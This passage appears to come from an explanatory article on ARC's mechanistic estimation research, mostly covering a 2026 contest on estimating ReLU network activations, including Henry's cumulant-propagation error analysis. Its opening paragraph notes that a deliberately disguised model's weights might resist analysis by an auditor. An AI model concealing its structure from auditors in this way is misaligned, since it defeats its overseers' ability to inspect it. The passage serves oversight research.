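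ARC concedes in the post that analysing the finished weights of a deliberately disguised model might be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model couldn't do this. ARC also admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

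### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd held a public contest to improve on cumulant propagation for random ReLU networks of width 256. AIcrowd scored each entry by its error in estimating the average activations of the last layer and by the computation it used. Entrants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. The networks had eight hidden layers in the warm-up round and 32 in Phase 1.

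At that depth, cumulant propagation was much less accurate than sampling. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) reports that ARC's second-order version had a mean squared error of 63 millionths on 40 of the challenge networks, about 39 times the error of Henry's own sampling entry (1.6 millionths).

To find the cause, Henry replaced some of the estimated quantities with their true values at every layer and let the calculation continue.

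| Quantities set to their true values | Final mean squared error (millionths) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Means | 1.6 |
| Variances | 180 |
| All variances and covariances | 100 |

Correcting the means removed nearly all of the error, but correcting the variances or covariances made it worse. Henry concludes that each layer adds a small bias to the means, and that errors in the covariances partly cancel this bias. A single layer's calculation was very accurate when it started from the true means and covariances, so the error came from repeating the calculation 32 times. Adding accurate third- and fourth-cumulant corrections at each layer also increased the final error, because it disrupted the same cancellation.

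Henry got better results by fitting small corrections to the calculation's estimates on other networks. This reduced the error to about 7.4 millionths, still higher than the sampling entry's. The corrected version also ran each network on 4,096 random inputs to measure some of the cumulants, so it was no longer purely mechanistic.

Henry reports that sampling methods won on accuracy in Phase 1, and a participant's survey of the entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, describes moment and cumulant methods as "closed as a competitor". *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by an entrant with the username skibidi toilet (2026), presents one alternative. It uses the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the output. The average output over Gaussian inputs is therefore a known constant times the average over all directions,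 which the entry estimates from carefully chosen inputs. At least one Phase 2 entry still used cumulants, building on ARC's third-order algorithm.

The contest measured average outputs, which sampling estimates well at any depth. It didn't test events too rare to appear in the samples, and Henry argues that such events are the main reason to keep working on analytic methods. But a method for rare events in deep networks would still have to control the bias that builds up from layer to layer, since a small shift in the mean can greatly change the probability of exceeding a threshold far from it.
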